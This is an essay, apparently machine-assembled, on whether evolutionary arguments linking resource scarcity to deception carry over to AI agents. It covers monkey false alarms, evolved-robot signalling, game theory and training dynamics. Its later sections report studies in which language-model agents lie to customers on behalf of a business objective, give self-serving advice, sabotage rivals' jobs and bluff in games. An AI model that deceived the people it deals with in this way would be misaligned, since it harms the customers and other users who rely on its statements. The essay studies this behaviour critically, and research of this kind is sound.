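# The evolutionary argument from scarcity to deception, and its limits for AI agents

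## The argument that scarcity favours deception, and the robot experiments behind it

The evolutionary argument from scarcity to deception holds that creatures competing for a limited resource will evolve to hide or falsify what they know about it. Biologists developed the argument for animal signals, and roboticists later reproduced part of the effect in simulated robots. Some writers, including the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, have applied similar evolutionary reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. How well the argument applies to them depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in the animal and robot studies that first supported it.

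An animal that finds food reveals it to others, by calling or just by standing there and eating, and they come to eat it too. The finder loses nothing by this when food is plentiful, but when food is scarce, every newcomer eats food that the finder would have had. A finder that keeps quiet or sends its rivals the wrong way then eats more and leaves more offspring, and if the offspring inherit the habit, it spreads. This can happen without any animal planning anything or having any idea of what another animal believes.

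### False alarms over bananas

Tufted capuchin monkeys in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, give a call known as the hiccup when they notice a wild cat or a snake. Monkeys that hear several hiccups in quick succession often look around, and sometimes flee. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) tested whether capuchins also use the call to clear rivals away from food. Wheeler spread between two and thirty bananas, cut into small pieces, over one to six wooden platforms hung from tree branches. A call counted as a false alarm only if nothing resembling a predator was nearby, no other monkey had called in the previous minute, the caller had not just been attacked, and the call had the rapid form typical of real danger.

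In 321 feeding experiments, Wheeler recorded 25 such false alarms, 24 of them from low-ranking monkeys. Among the monkeys Wheeler observed at least twenty times, seven of the eight subordinates called falsely in their first twenty trials, and none of the four dominants did. This is what the argument predicts, since only a dominant monkey can push a rival off a platform. Callers also tended to be well placed to benefit, with 20 of the 25 calls coming from within two metres of food, compared with about 11 expected by chance. In ten cases at least one neighbour fled, and in seven of those the caller probably ate more as a result.

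Wheeler's prediction that monkeys would give more false alarms when food was scarcer was one that failed. Eight monkeys gave false alarms more often when more than ten bananas were on offer, and three did so more often when there were ten or fewer, a difference that chance could explain. The layout of the food mattered more. False alarms were more common when the bananas were on one to three platforms, where a dominant animal can guard them, than when they were spread across four to six.

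The argument therefore requires scarcity in the sense of rivalry, where one agent's use of the resource leaves less for the others. A small total supply is neither necessary nor sufficient. A later study of another species, *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, found a higher rate of deceptive alarms when competition for food was high. This fits the argument, although the researchers acknowledge that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress.

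### Deception without intent, and concealment

Wheeler did not conclude that the monkeys mean to deceive. A capuchin may once have called near food, seen the others run, got a banana, and learned that calling gets it food. Or the stress of being shut out from good food may trigger the call. Biologists use the term functional deception to cover such cases without settling what goes on in the animal's head. It means behaviour that leads another agent to a false belief or a wrong action, and that persists because it benefits the deceiver.

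The last part of the definition separates deception from error. A monkey that mistakes a peccary in the undergrowth for a jaguar also misleads its neighbours, but any benefit it gets is not why it keeps making the mistake. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, say the usual biological definition has three parts: a signal that carries false information, a sender that benefits, and a receiver that does worse than it could have. They reject the second and third parts as strict requirements, and argue that a trait is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whatever the gains and losses on a given occasion. The dispute matters little for contests over food, because these contests already have a winner and a loser.

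Concealment means withholding or suppressing information that a rival could use, without sending a false signal in its place. Wheeler calls this passive deception and false signalling active deception, suspects that the passive kind is more common because it is harder to detect, and mentions critics who deny that failing to do others a favour is cheating at all. The two also affect rivals differently. A rival that believes a false alarm runs from a leopard that does not exist, while silence leaves it knowing no less than before. This distinction matters for interpreting the robot experiment, because evidence that competition leads to silence is not by itself evidence that it leads to false signals.

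### The robots that learned to stay dark

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, asked how evolution would change the information that competitors reveal by accident. They modelled a square arena three metres on a side, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both sources gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at very close range, when its floor sensors detected the colour of the paper disc underneath. Ten robots shared the arena in trials of 1,200 time units. Each robot earned a point for every unit spent at the food and lost a point for every unit at the poison.

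Each robot moved on two tracks and had a 360-degree camera and a ring of lamps that could emit blue light visible to the other robots. Lighting the lamps carried no penalty, but attracting others to the food could make a robot lose its place there, because only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away.

The experiments ran in a computer simulation of the physics of real robots, which allowed the team to evolve 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations and repeat the whole process 20 times. A small neural network controlled each robot, with 33 connections linking eleven sensor inputs to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the blue light. An artificial genome of 264 bits, eight for each connection, fixed the connection strengths for the robot's whole life, so robots learned nothing from experience and their behaviour changed only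 as the population evolved.

The first genomes were random. After each generation, the program ranked all 1,000 robots by their individual scores over ten trials and kept the best 200 as parents. It paired them at random, exchanged parts of their genomes with a probability of 0.2, mutated each bit with a probability of 0.01, and randomly assigned the 1,000 offspring to new groups of ten. Group members were therefore no more closely related to one another than to the rest of the population, so a robot that helped its companions find food did not help copies of its own genes spread.

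Mitri and colleagues began with a control experiment in which the robots flashed blue light at random, half of the time. The flashing still became informative, because robots that found the food stayed there and so concentrated the light around it. From the third generation onwards there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth the robots steered towards blue.

In the main experiment the genome also controlled the light. For the first few generations the robots still shone about half the time wherever they were, and the information in the light rose as they got better at finding food. The team measured this information on a scale from 0 (no connection between the direction of the light and the direction of the food) to 1 (a perfect connection). It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell steeply until about generation 46, because crowding gave robots that stayed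 dark at the food an advantage over those that shone there. After generation 52 a robot was much less likely to shine at the food than at the poison.

The robots never entirely stopped shining their lights at the food. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback between signalling and response. Shining at the food harms a robot only to the extent that others respond to blue light. As light at the food grew rarer, blue became a poorer guide to food, and the robots' attraction to it, which had risen until generation 36, declined until about generation 200. A robot that still shone at the food then drew fewer rivals and lost fewer points, so selection against shining weakened. After about 50 to 100 generations, shining had settled at a level where mutation restored it about as fast as this weak selection removed it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never shone at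 the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half of the time.

The evidence for this feedback is moderate. Selection against shining rose and fell with the robots' attraction to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions. The team also cut mutation and recombination a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards. Shining at the food then dropped from 12 to 8 per cent of the time, as expected if mutation was maintaining the behaviour. The light did not become less informative, because the robots had become better foragers and more of them stood at the food.

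Almost all of this is concealment. The robots evolved to stop revealing where the food was, and the paper reports no case of a robot luring its rivals to the wrong place. The higher rate of shining near the poison could in principle have misled others, but on average the robots kept steering towards blue light until generation 500, as one would expect if the light were still weakly associated with food. Popular coverage was less careful. Yong (2009) called the result deception in the title *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. According to the review *After 150 years of watching*, an earlier experiment from the same group, in 2007, did yield deceptive strategies.

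### When misleading a rival pays

Scarcity alone does not determine whether misleading others is worthwhile. The payoff condition below is an inequality devised for this reference, not taken from a published model, and its numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose that a sender knows of a resource worth V. If it signals truthfully, a receiver comes and takes a share s. If it sends a misleading signal, the receiver believes it with probability r, stays away, and so loses s·V, plus a further cost t for the wasted errand. A receiver that does not believe the signal comes and takes its share anyway. The sender puts a weight w on the receiver's payoff, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that the receiver's losses count as much as the sender's own. Finally, the sender pays a penalty c for deception with probability p. Misleading the receiver then pays better than telling the truth when

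r·s·V − w·r·(s·V + t) − p·c > 0

With V = 10, s = 0.4, r = 0.5, t = 1, p = 0.1 and c = 5, the expected gain from keeping the receiver away is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A sender with w = 0 therefore has a net gain of 1.5 from misleading the receiver. A sender with w = 1 also counts the receiver's expected loss of 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 2.5 in full, which brings the total to −1.0. The total changes sign at w = 0.6, even though the food is equally scarce in every case.

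At w = 1 the contested share cancels out of the sum, because the receiver loses whatever the sender keeps. Only the wasted errand and the penalty remain, so no increase in V can make misleading worthwhile. Enforcement can also deter an indifferent sender. With w = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, misleading is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a penalty reaches 0.4.

The robots are an extreme case of this condition. Random grouping put w at 0, there was no punishment, and staying dark doesn't send other robots to the wrong place, so t is also 0. If r is the chance that darkness keeps a rival away, the remaining term is r·s·V, which is positive as long as any rival would have followed the light. As the robots became less attracted to blue, r shrank towards zero. The advantage of hiding shrank with it but never became a disadvantage, which is the stall that Mitri and colleagues observed.

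### Receivers learn, and r falls

Receivers benefit if they stop believing signals that make them lose food. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that the same monkeys fled after 27.3 per cent of unexplained alarms in ordinary circumstances, but after only 7.6 per cent during the banana experiments. They looked around about equally often in both settings, which takes little effort and doesn't require them to leave the feeding platform.

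The monkeys probably did not hear a difference between false and genuine alarms. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, found at most minimal acoustic differences between the two, and when they played false alarms away from food, the monkeys reacted as often as they did to genuine ones. Their response seems to depend on the setting instead. It is still unclear whether the monkeys distrust alarms near food or just ignore all calls while they compete for it.

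How far r falls depends on how much a receiver loses by ignoring a true signal. A monkey that ignores a real alarm may die, while one that heeds a false alarm loses a piece of banana, so it makes sense to keep heeding alarms even when many are false. This difference is why so many documented cases of false signalling over food involve alarm calls. Lies should be less successful where ignoring a true signal does little harm. In the model in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, a plant can signal an attack that has not happened, so that its neighbours waste resources on defence. Such dishonesty can spread for a time, but selection then favours neighbours that ignore the signal, and the dishonesty does not last.

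Receivers can also discriminate between senders. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played warning calls to breeding Siberian jays, whose neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at the breeders' food. The jays fled sooner when the calls came from former group members than when they came from neighbours or strangers.

Deceivers adapt in turn. Drongos, African birds that use false alarms to steal food, can imitate the alarms of other species. National Geographic (2014) reported on playback tests in which pied babblers ignored an alarm once they had heard the same type three times, but fled again if the third was a different species' alarm. In the illustration above, misleading no longer benefits an indifferent sender once r drops to 0.125, but changing the call can raise r again.

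Economists reached a related result about "cheap talk", meaning messages that cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything, by assuming that everyone reasons perfectly from the start. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who knows the value of some quantity and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender is deliberately vague and reveals only which of several ranges the value falls in. Under further assumptions, they also showed that the closer the two sides' preferences are, the more informative communication is, in the sense that the receiver can expect to do better.

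*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017), a lecture on this line of work, explains the two extreme cases. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, an informative message would help the receiver and hurt the sender. The sender would therefore do better to send noise, and the receiver, knowing this, ignores the message.

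This result counts against a simple reading of the scarcity argument. Pure conflict over a resource does destroy honest communication, but it leaves fully rational parties with only silence or noise. Nobody is fooled, because lying succeeds only when receivers believe more than they should.

Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by matching the true number, and the sender wanted the choice to exceed it by 0, 1 or 2. When the gap was 2, theory predicted that receivers would ignore the message. Senders exaggerated but were more truthful than predicted, and receivers trusted them more than was in their own interest. As the theory predicted, messages became less informative as the gap widened. Crawford's explanation is that most people think only a step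 or two ahead about what others will do. When such players are common, even a fully rational receiver can be deceived, because it is sensible to assume that the sender is one of them.

### What turns a payoff into a habit

In biology, natural selection links what is advantageous to what animals do. Capuchins don't solve inequalities to decide how to act, and neither do networks with 33 connections. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour, these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (their fitness), and fitness is heritable, meaning that the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. The summary specifies no mechanism of inheritance,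 and Lewontin noted that cultural transmission would work as well as genes.

The robots meet all three conditions by design, because their genomes differed, the top fifth by score became parents, and the offspring carried copies of the parents' genomes. The capuchins are a less certain case, because Wheeler counted bananas rather than offspring. If each monkey learns the trick for itself, the behaviour comes from reward within its lifetime, whereas the argument attributes it to selection.

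Scarcity is missing from Lewontin's list, and deliberately so. Competition for a resource in short supply is, in Lewontin's words, "not integral to the argument". Two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The converse holds as well, since agents can compete for something scarce without anything about them passing to a next generation. Selection and scarcity are separate conditions, and the step from competition to evolved deception needs both of them, along with two more. It assumes that:

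1. **Success determines what persists.** What an agent wins in the contest has to decide whether its way of behaving continues. In the robot experiment the foraging score settled which robots became parents, and nothing else did.
2. **Variants are selected.** There has to be a population of agents that differ in how open or misleading they are, and some of them must be copied or kept more often than others.
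3. **The resource is truly scarce.** A rival that learns the truth has to take something that the sender would otherwise have had. If s·V is zero, there is nothing to gain by misleading anyone.
4. **Nobody outside the contest corrects the deceiver.** Rivals may learn to disbelieve, as the capuchins and the jays apparently do, but no third party may step in to detect the deception and punish, alter or remove the agent responsible. In the forest there was no such party, and Mitri and colleagues, who could have rewritten any genome they disliked, let the scores decide.

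## Rewards chosen by designers in place of survival

A capuchin's fitness depends on food, predators, disease and other monkeys. No one sets the criteria for it or can change them so that a monkey leaves more offspring whenever its neighbour eats well. Training instead pushes an AI agent to increase its reward, a number calculated by a rule that its designers write, either in computer code or as instructions to another model that does the scoring. The rule can count other agents' success or subtract points for false statements, and the designers can change it if they dislike the results.

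The evolved robots fall between the two cases. Their genomes spread by copying and mutation, as in nature, but researchers wrote the rule that gave a point for food and took one away for poison. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) uses an older distinction between explicit scoring rules, which reward particular behaviours, and implicit ones, which measure only the outcome. Robots given a bonus for signalling would evolve signals, but it would be hard to tell whether the signals had evolved because they were useful. The foraging score was implicit and did not measure honesty, so the robots' signals could become honest or misleading depending on which earned more points.

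### Setting the weight and the penalty

Designers control two parts of the payoff condition: the weight w that a sender puts on the receiver's payoff, and the expected penalty p·c. With the earlier numbers, the net gain from misleading is 1.5 − 2.5w, which reaches zero at w = 0.6. In general, the break-even weight is

w* = (r·s·V − p·c) / (r·(s·V + t))

The weight w* depends on how much the resource is worth. If the resource is worth 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, w* rises from 0.6 to about 0.95. An agent with a weight of 0.8 would therefore be honest when the resource is worth 10 but misleading when it is worth 100.

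Concealment is also harder to remove than false signalling. An agent that stays silent doesn't send others on a wasted errand, so t is zero and the break-even weight for the original prize rises to 0.75. If silence works as often as a lie and carries the same penalty, an agent with a weight of 0.7 will not lie about the food but will still keep quiet about it.

Genetic relatedness is the biological counterpart to w. Under Hamilton's rule, a behaviour that costs one animal and benefits another spreads when the benefit, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the cost. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) found that altruism in simulated foraging robots depended on relatedness, costs and benefits. Animals inherit their relatedness, whereas a designer can choose any weight for any pair of agents.

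Penalizing deception requires a way to measure it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) staged conversations between language models, such as one in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. Their measure, belief misalignment, is how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts after each thing the speaker says. It captures effects on the listener that can build up over several turns, even if no single sentence looks especially deceptive. The team also trained a model with a reward designed to reduce deception, and it was 77.6 per cent less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models.

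Rewarding human approval is a less direct approach. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43 per cent, although the models they tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, are now old. Penalties are also difficult to apply in practice. In the seller's case, the model that judged the conversations had a list of the true facts about the house. A grader without such a list will miss many false statements, which lowers p however large the designers make c.

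### The same food under four selection regimes

A robot experiment shows how much the scoring rule matters when the food supply stays the same. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used much the same arena as the later study in which robots stopped lighting up near the food, and again only eight of the ten robots could fit around it.

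The team varied whether each colony consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and how the 200 parents of the next generation were selected. The parents were either the robots with the best individual scores or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies, regardless of individual score. For each of the four combinations, the team evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations and compared them with control populations of robots whose lamps did not work.

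| Colony members | Basis for choosing parents | Signals that evolved | Foraging compared with no lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Honest | Better |
| Clones | Individual score | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Misleading | Worse |

Among clones under colony-level selection, honest signals took two forms, with 12 populations coming to shine near the food and eight near the poison. The robots' responses generally matched. They approached blue light in all 12 of the first group and avoided it in seven of the other eight. Populations that shone near the food scored higher, averaging 259.6 against 197.0 for those that shone near the poison.

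The other two honest regimes produced weaker warnings. In populations that signalled near the poison, clones under colony-level selection lit up 82.3 per cent of the time when they detected it, compared with 18.3 per cent for clones under individual selection and 24.0 per cent for unrelated robots under colony-level selection.

With unrelated robots and individual selection, every population tended to emit blue light away from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 populations, robots were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction arose early, when robots still emitted light at random and blue light was a useful guide to food. Once robots were attracted to the light, emitting it away from the food would have drawn rivals away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if selection were slowly reducing robots' response to a misleading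 signal.

The later paper on this regime described its outcome as information suppression, a difference that depends partly on the baseline. Compared with robots whose lamps flash at random, robots that avoid shining at the food are withholding information. But the 2007 colonies also did worse than colonies with no working lamps, which withholding information alone would not explain. The light must have done some harm, most plausibly by sending robots to the wrong places.

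This fourth regime is the only one in which w is zero. A clone that eats well helps to spread the genome it shares with the signaller, and under colony-level selection a companion's meal raises the score that both depend on. Three of the four regimes therefore produced honest signals about food, even though food was equally contested in all four.

However, among the control colonies without lamps, unrelated robots under colony-level selection foraged worst. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to differences in how efficiently selection worked. Colony-level selection was probably less efficient because choosing whole colonies also keeps the poor foragers in them. Designers who reward agents for a team's results may face a similar problem, because those results are a less precise measure of how well each agent did.

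If w is the important factor, signals should become more reliable as relatedness increases. Mitri, Floreano and Keller tested this in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, using groups of eight robots with room for only six at the food. They always selected parents by individual score and varied relatedness across five levels from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each level. Blue light became a more reliable guide to food as relatedness rose (correlation 0.58). Foraging improved up to a relatedness of 0.75 and did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1. Unrelated robots foraged worse than robots that could not see blue light. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found a similar pattern in bacteria, whose chemical signalling partly broke down when relatedness was low.

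Common interest does not guarantee communication. Montes-Gonzalez evolved pairs of robots that shared a genome and a score, and there was enough room at the food for both. In the one run in which the robots had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using their signal. Without a compass, three runs in a small arena reached similar scores, although one pair signalled about the food, another left its signal on permanently, and the third did not use its signal. Silence is therefore weak evidence of concealment, since an agent's partner may already know what it could say.

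### A shared goal under the same survival costs

With language models, a designer can set w with one sentence in the prompt. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) placed five small models, of roughly four to nine billion parameters, in a simulated economy for 30 rounds. The models lost energy for every token, or fragment of text, they generated, and the larger ones lost more per token. They gained energy by doing jobs, which were multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

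The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the total energy of all agents, which sets w in the payoff condition to 0 or 1. They kept the rules and prices the same and ran each version five times.

Agents with the individual goal never donated in the basic version. With the shared goal, donations made up 29 per cent of one small model's actions and between 3 and 13 per cent of three others'. Nearly all the donated energy went to the two largest models, which used the most and ran out first. The main donor gained 1.39 units of energy for every unit it used under the individual goal. Under the shared goal, it gained only 0.71 and ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

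Halving the number of jobs had no comparable effect. Agents with the individual goal still made no donations, and donations still made up 24 per cent of the main donor's actions in the shared-goal version. But a shared goal alone did not lead agents to donate. When the researchers charged all models the same rate per token, no agent ran out of energy and none donated under either goal.

The study recorded the advice that agents gave one another before each round. Agents with the individual goal more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one themselves. Anyone following this advice would have had to share the payment. The researchers did not adjust the counts of these recommendations for how many agents were active, but in the basic version activity was similar, at about 109 active agent-rounds per run under the individual goal and 112 under the shared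 one. Hansen and colleagues see the advice as a sign of self-serving communication. It is not clear evidence of deception, because the study did not measure deception directly or test whether the agents gave false reasons for their advice or knew that it was bad.

Open sabotage was rare. In a version where agents could spend 10 units to make a job worthless, only one model did so, four times, and only under the individual goal. An agent that sabotaged a job used up its turn and lost the chance to earn, whereas it gave up nothing extra by giving bad advice instead of good.

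These results come from small models and few runs, and Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change them. The experiment shows that existing models act on a goal stated in their prompt, even when doing so puts their own continued operation at risk. Because it involved no training, it does not show what habits the models would develop if a reward favoured one goal or the other over many rounds of training.

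### Whether a deployed model has anything at stake

Some critics of the evolutionary argument say that AI systems have no interests that deception could serve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), starts from the biological idea that a deceiver gains something at the expense of the deceived. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what they do, but its genes benefit because moths with convincing markings leave more copies of them.

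Boudry argues that a language model, once deployed, has no stake in being believed, since its future propagation does not depend on whether anyone believes its false statements. On this view, AI systems only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to have romantic feelings. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough on its own.

Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and keeps those that perform tasks well. It does not act on whole systems that must survive to pass anything on, and training does not reward a system for persisting. Models can still imitate human concern for survival because they learn from human writing. Drexler regards such behaviour as a learned, context-dependent pattern that developers can modify,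 unlike the drives that organise every feature of an animal.

These arguments are a good reason not to generalize directly from animals to AI. A robot's score at the food determined whether its genome was passed on, but a language model that loses a sale faces no equivalent consequence. Competition between deployed models does not by itself give them a reason to protect themselves or to lie for that purpose.

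But Boudry applies the test at the wrong time. A moth too old to breed still has deceptive wing markings, although they no longer help it pass on its genes. The markings are deceptive because they misled predators in the past and spread for that reason. Similarly, when Floreano and colleagues transferred evolved genomes to physical robots at the end of their experiment, the robots behaved as the simulated ones had, even though no further selection depended on their behavior.

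For a language model, the relevant history is its training. If training rewarded misleading outputs because they produced sales or approval, the model may keep producing them after its parameters are fixed. This is functional deception, which does not require the model to benefit. Boudry could fairly reply that the company gains and the model does not, but the customer is misled either way.

Many commercial rewards also resemble the contest over food. Two agents bidding for one contract cannot both win it, and a rater who picks the better of two answers rejects the other. Sometimes the conflict is with the customer, since a company that denies a refund keeps money the customer would otherwise get back. The next section describes El and Zou's training experiment, which tests whether rewards of this kind make models more misleading.

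Existing models sometimes lie when honesty conflicts with an assigned goal, even when their survival is not at issue. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which models act as customer-service agents. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. It then receives a private business objective that favours the company, with no instruction to lie. The researchers count false claims only if the model answered the neutral question correctly.

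On average, the 18 models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on how trusting the simulated customer was. Since the models all had the same incentive, this variation suggests that differences between them, including how their developers trained them, strongly affect their behaviour.

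The customer's trust had little effect on how often models lied, but it strongly affected whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most often, about 18 per cent of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58 per cent with trusting ones. A sender following the payoff condition would lie more as r rises. However, the researchers did not tell the models how trusting the customer was, so the similar rates of lying are not good evidence that the chance of success has no effect on whether models lie.

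KnownLieBench shows that a model can make a claim that contradicts what it has just identified as true, even when its survival is not at stake, but it does not establish why. Past training may have rewarded similar statements, or the model may be imitating human sales staff or treating the business objective as an order. Only the first explanation would clearly meet the functional definition, which requires that the behaviour persists because it brought a benefit.

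The researchers also trained some models further on the test. Training for honesty reduced lying, but rewards that favoured the company did not clearly increase it. This counts against the idea that any reward gained at someone else's expense quickly produces more deception, although the experiments were small.

The "no stake" argument establishes that ordinary training gives models no general drive to survive. A model rewarded for closing sales has no evident reason to lie about unrelated matters to avoid being shut down, but the argument does not show that it will be truthful about the product. Drexler does not claim that it will be, and expects selection to favour systems that are good at pleasing people, possibly in ways that harm them. A note to the essay also lists reinforcement learning, imitation of humans and economic pressure as possible sources of self-preserving behaviour.

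Whether anything is at stake after deployment depends on what developers do with the results. Drexler describes fleet learning, in which many deployed copies of a system share parameter updates based on their combined experience. If those updates favour whatever closed a sale, one copy's successful lie can make every later copy more likely to lie. Deception then affects which behaviours persist, even though no individual system needs to survive.

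## Gradient training in place of selection

Evolved robots and language models both improve through scoring, but in different ways. The program that evolved Mitri and colleagues' robots copied and mutated the genomes with the best scores, without analyzing why they scored well.

Gradient training usually adjusts a single model. The model produces some outputs, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. The training program then calculates which small change to the model's internal numbers, known as weights, would have increased the reward. It makes that change and repeats the process with new outputs, often thousands of times. Selection, by contrast, finds improvements by trying out whole variants.

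### One payoff, two growth rates

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation, which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains as a comparison between a strategy's fitness and the average fitness of the population. If a share x of the population deceives and the rest are honest, the share grows at the rate

dx/dt = x·(f − f̄)

where f is the payoff to deceivers and f̄ is the average payoff. Because the average includes the deceivers themselves, f − f̄ equals (1 − x)·d, where d is how much more deception pays than honesty. In the earlier example, an indifferent sender gained 1.5 by misleading its rival. If 10 per cent of the population deceives, that share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.135.

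Now replace the population with one agent that deceives with probability x. A simple agent of this kind stores one number for each action, a for deceiving and b for honesty, and turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

x = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Policy-gradient methods adjust such numbers in the direction that raises the expected reward. Here they raise a at the rate x(1 − x)d and lower b at the same rate, if the learning rate (the size of the steps) is 1. A small change in the gap between a and b then changes x by x(1 − x) times as much. Together these give

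dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²·d

which for the same numbers is 2 × 0.01 × 0.81 × 1.5 = 0.0243.

Deception becomes more common under both rules, and would become rarer if honesty had the higher payoff. The policy gradient changes its frequency at 2x(1 − x) times the speed of the replicator equation, or 0.18 times in this case. A designer can raise the learning rate to close that gap, but the factor depends on x and is only about 0.02 at 1 per cent deception. Deception takes about half as long to rise from 1 to 10 per cent as from 10 to 90 per cent under the replicator equation, but more than three times as long under the policy gradient. A behaviour's starting frequency therefore matters much more in gradient training than in selection.

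*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same kind of update for any number of options, and notes that it resembles the replicator equation but doesn't quite match it. The two match if the program uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than a and b. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) obtained replicator dynamics with a one-line change that bypasses the softmax step. The resulting method adapted to changing conditions faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

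The formal link between learning and selection is older than these methods. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a rule from psychology, now usually called cross learning. As *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) describes it, the agent picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, then uses the reward it receives to update them. In the standard form of the rule, the chosen action becomes more likely in proportion to the reward. If the agent deceives with probability x, each deceptive act raises x by (1 − x) times the reward for deceiving, and each honest act lowers x by x times the reward for honesty. The average change in x is x(1 − x)d, exactly as in the replicator equation.

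Börgers and Sarin proved that as the learning steps become very small, the path of learning converges to the replicator dynamics. A working-paper version gives conditions for this match, so it does not hold for every learning rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) extends the comparison to mutation, which corresponds to the bonus that many training programs give a model for keeping its choices varied.

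### What changes without a population

In gradient training, the probability that one model deceives takes the place of the share of a population that deceives. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence. Nothing has to reproduce, so Lewontin's condition that fitness be heritable does not apply. The model's behavior carries over from one training step to the next because each step changes the weights only slightly.

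Variation is still necessary, but it can be among the outputs of one model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called GRPO to train a bargaining agent. The model produces a group of outputs, the program scores each one relative to the others, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. This loosely resembles the replicator equation, with the group of outputs in place of the population.

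A small population can lose a variant for good when its last carrier dies, but a softmax policy never reduces an action's probability to zero. Training against deception can therefore make it too rare to notice while leaving it available if rewards later change. In practice, however, if the model never deceives during training, there is no successful deception to reinforce.

Learning also stops when training stops, unless developers train the model further on results from deployment, as in fleet learning. A deployed model can still adapt to what it reads in a conversation, but that adaptation normally disappears when the conversation ends. A model with fixed weights may therefore keep producing a misleading sales pitch after customers have learned to ignore it.

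Thousands of copies of a model may run on the same weights, much as the cloned robots shared a genome. The robots evolved honest signals because misleading a companion harmed a copy of the same genome, but gradient training may leave out that harm. If two copies compete and the program credits each message only with the sender's winnings, training strengthens a message that won by misleading an identical copy. The weight w reaches 1 only if the copies share a reward as well as their weights.

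### Deception learned from human text

The robots began with random genomes, and their light acquired a meaning only as they evolved. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, including sales talk, spy novels and accounts of fraud. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that models are already good at imitating broad types of character before any training as an assistant. Deception therefore doesn't have to arise for the first time during reward training.

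*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports on a game in which language-model agents announced their next move and then acted. When the rules did not permit lying, 44 per cent of the announcements were still dishonest, and permission raised the figure to 65 per cent. The 44 per cent may overstate lying, because an agent that changes its mind also fails to do what it announced. Most of the dishonest announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone other than the announced target. Permission had little effect on how often agents promised peace and then attacked. In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents deceived at a rate above 0.84 even before the researchers let them rewrite their own prompts.

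These high starting rates largely remove the slow early phase of gradient training. At 44 per cent, the factor 2x(1 − x) is 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5.

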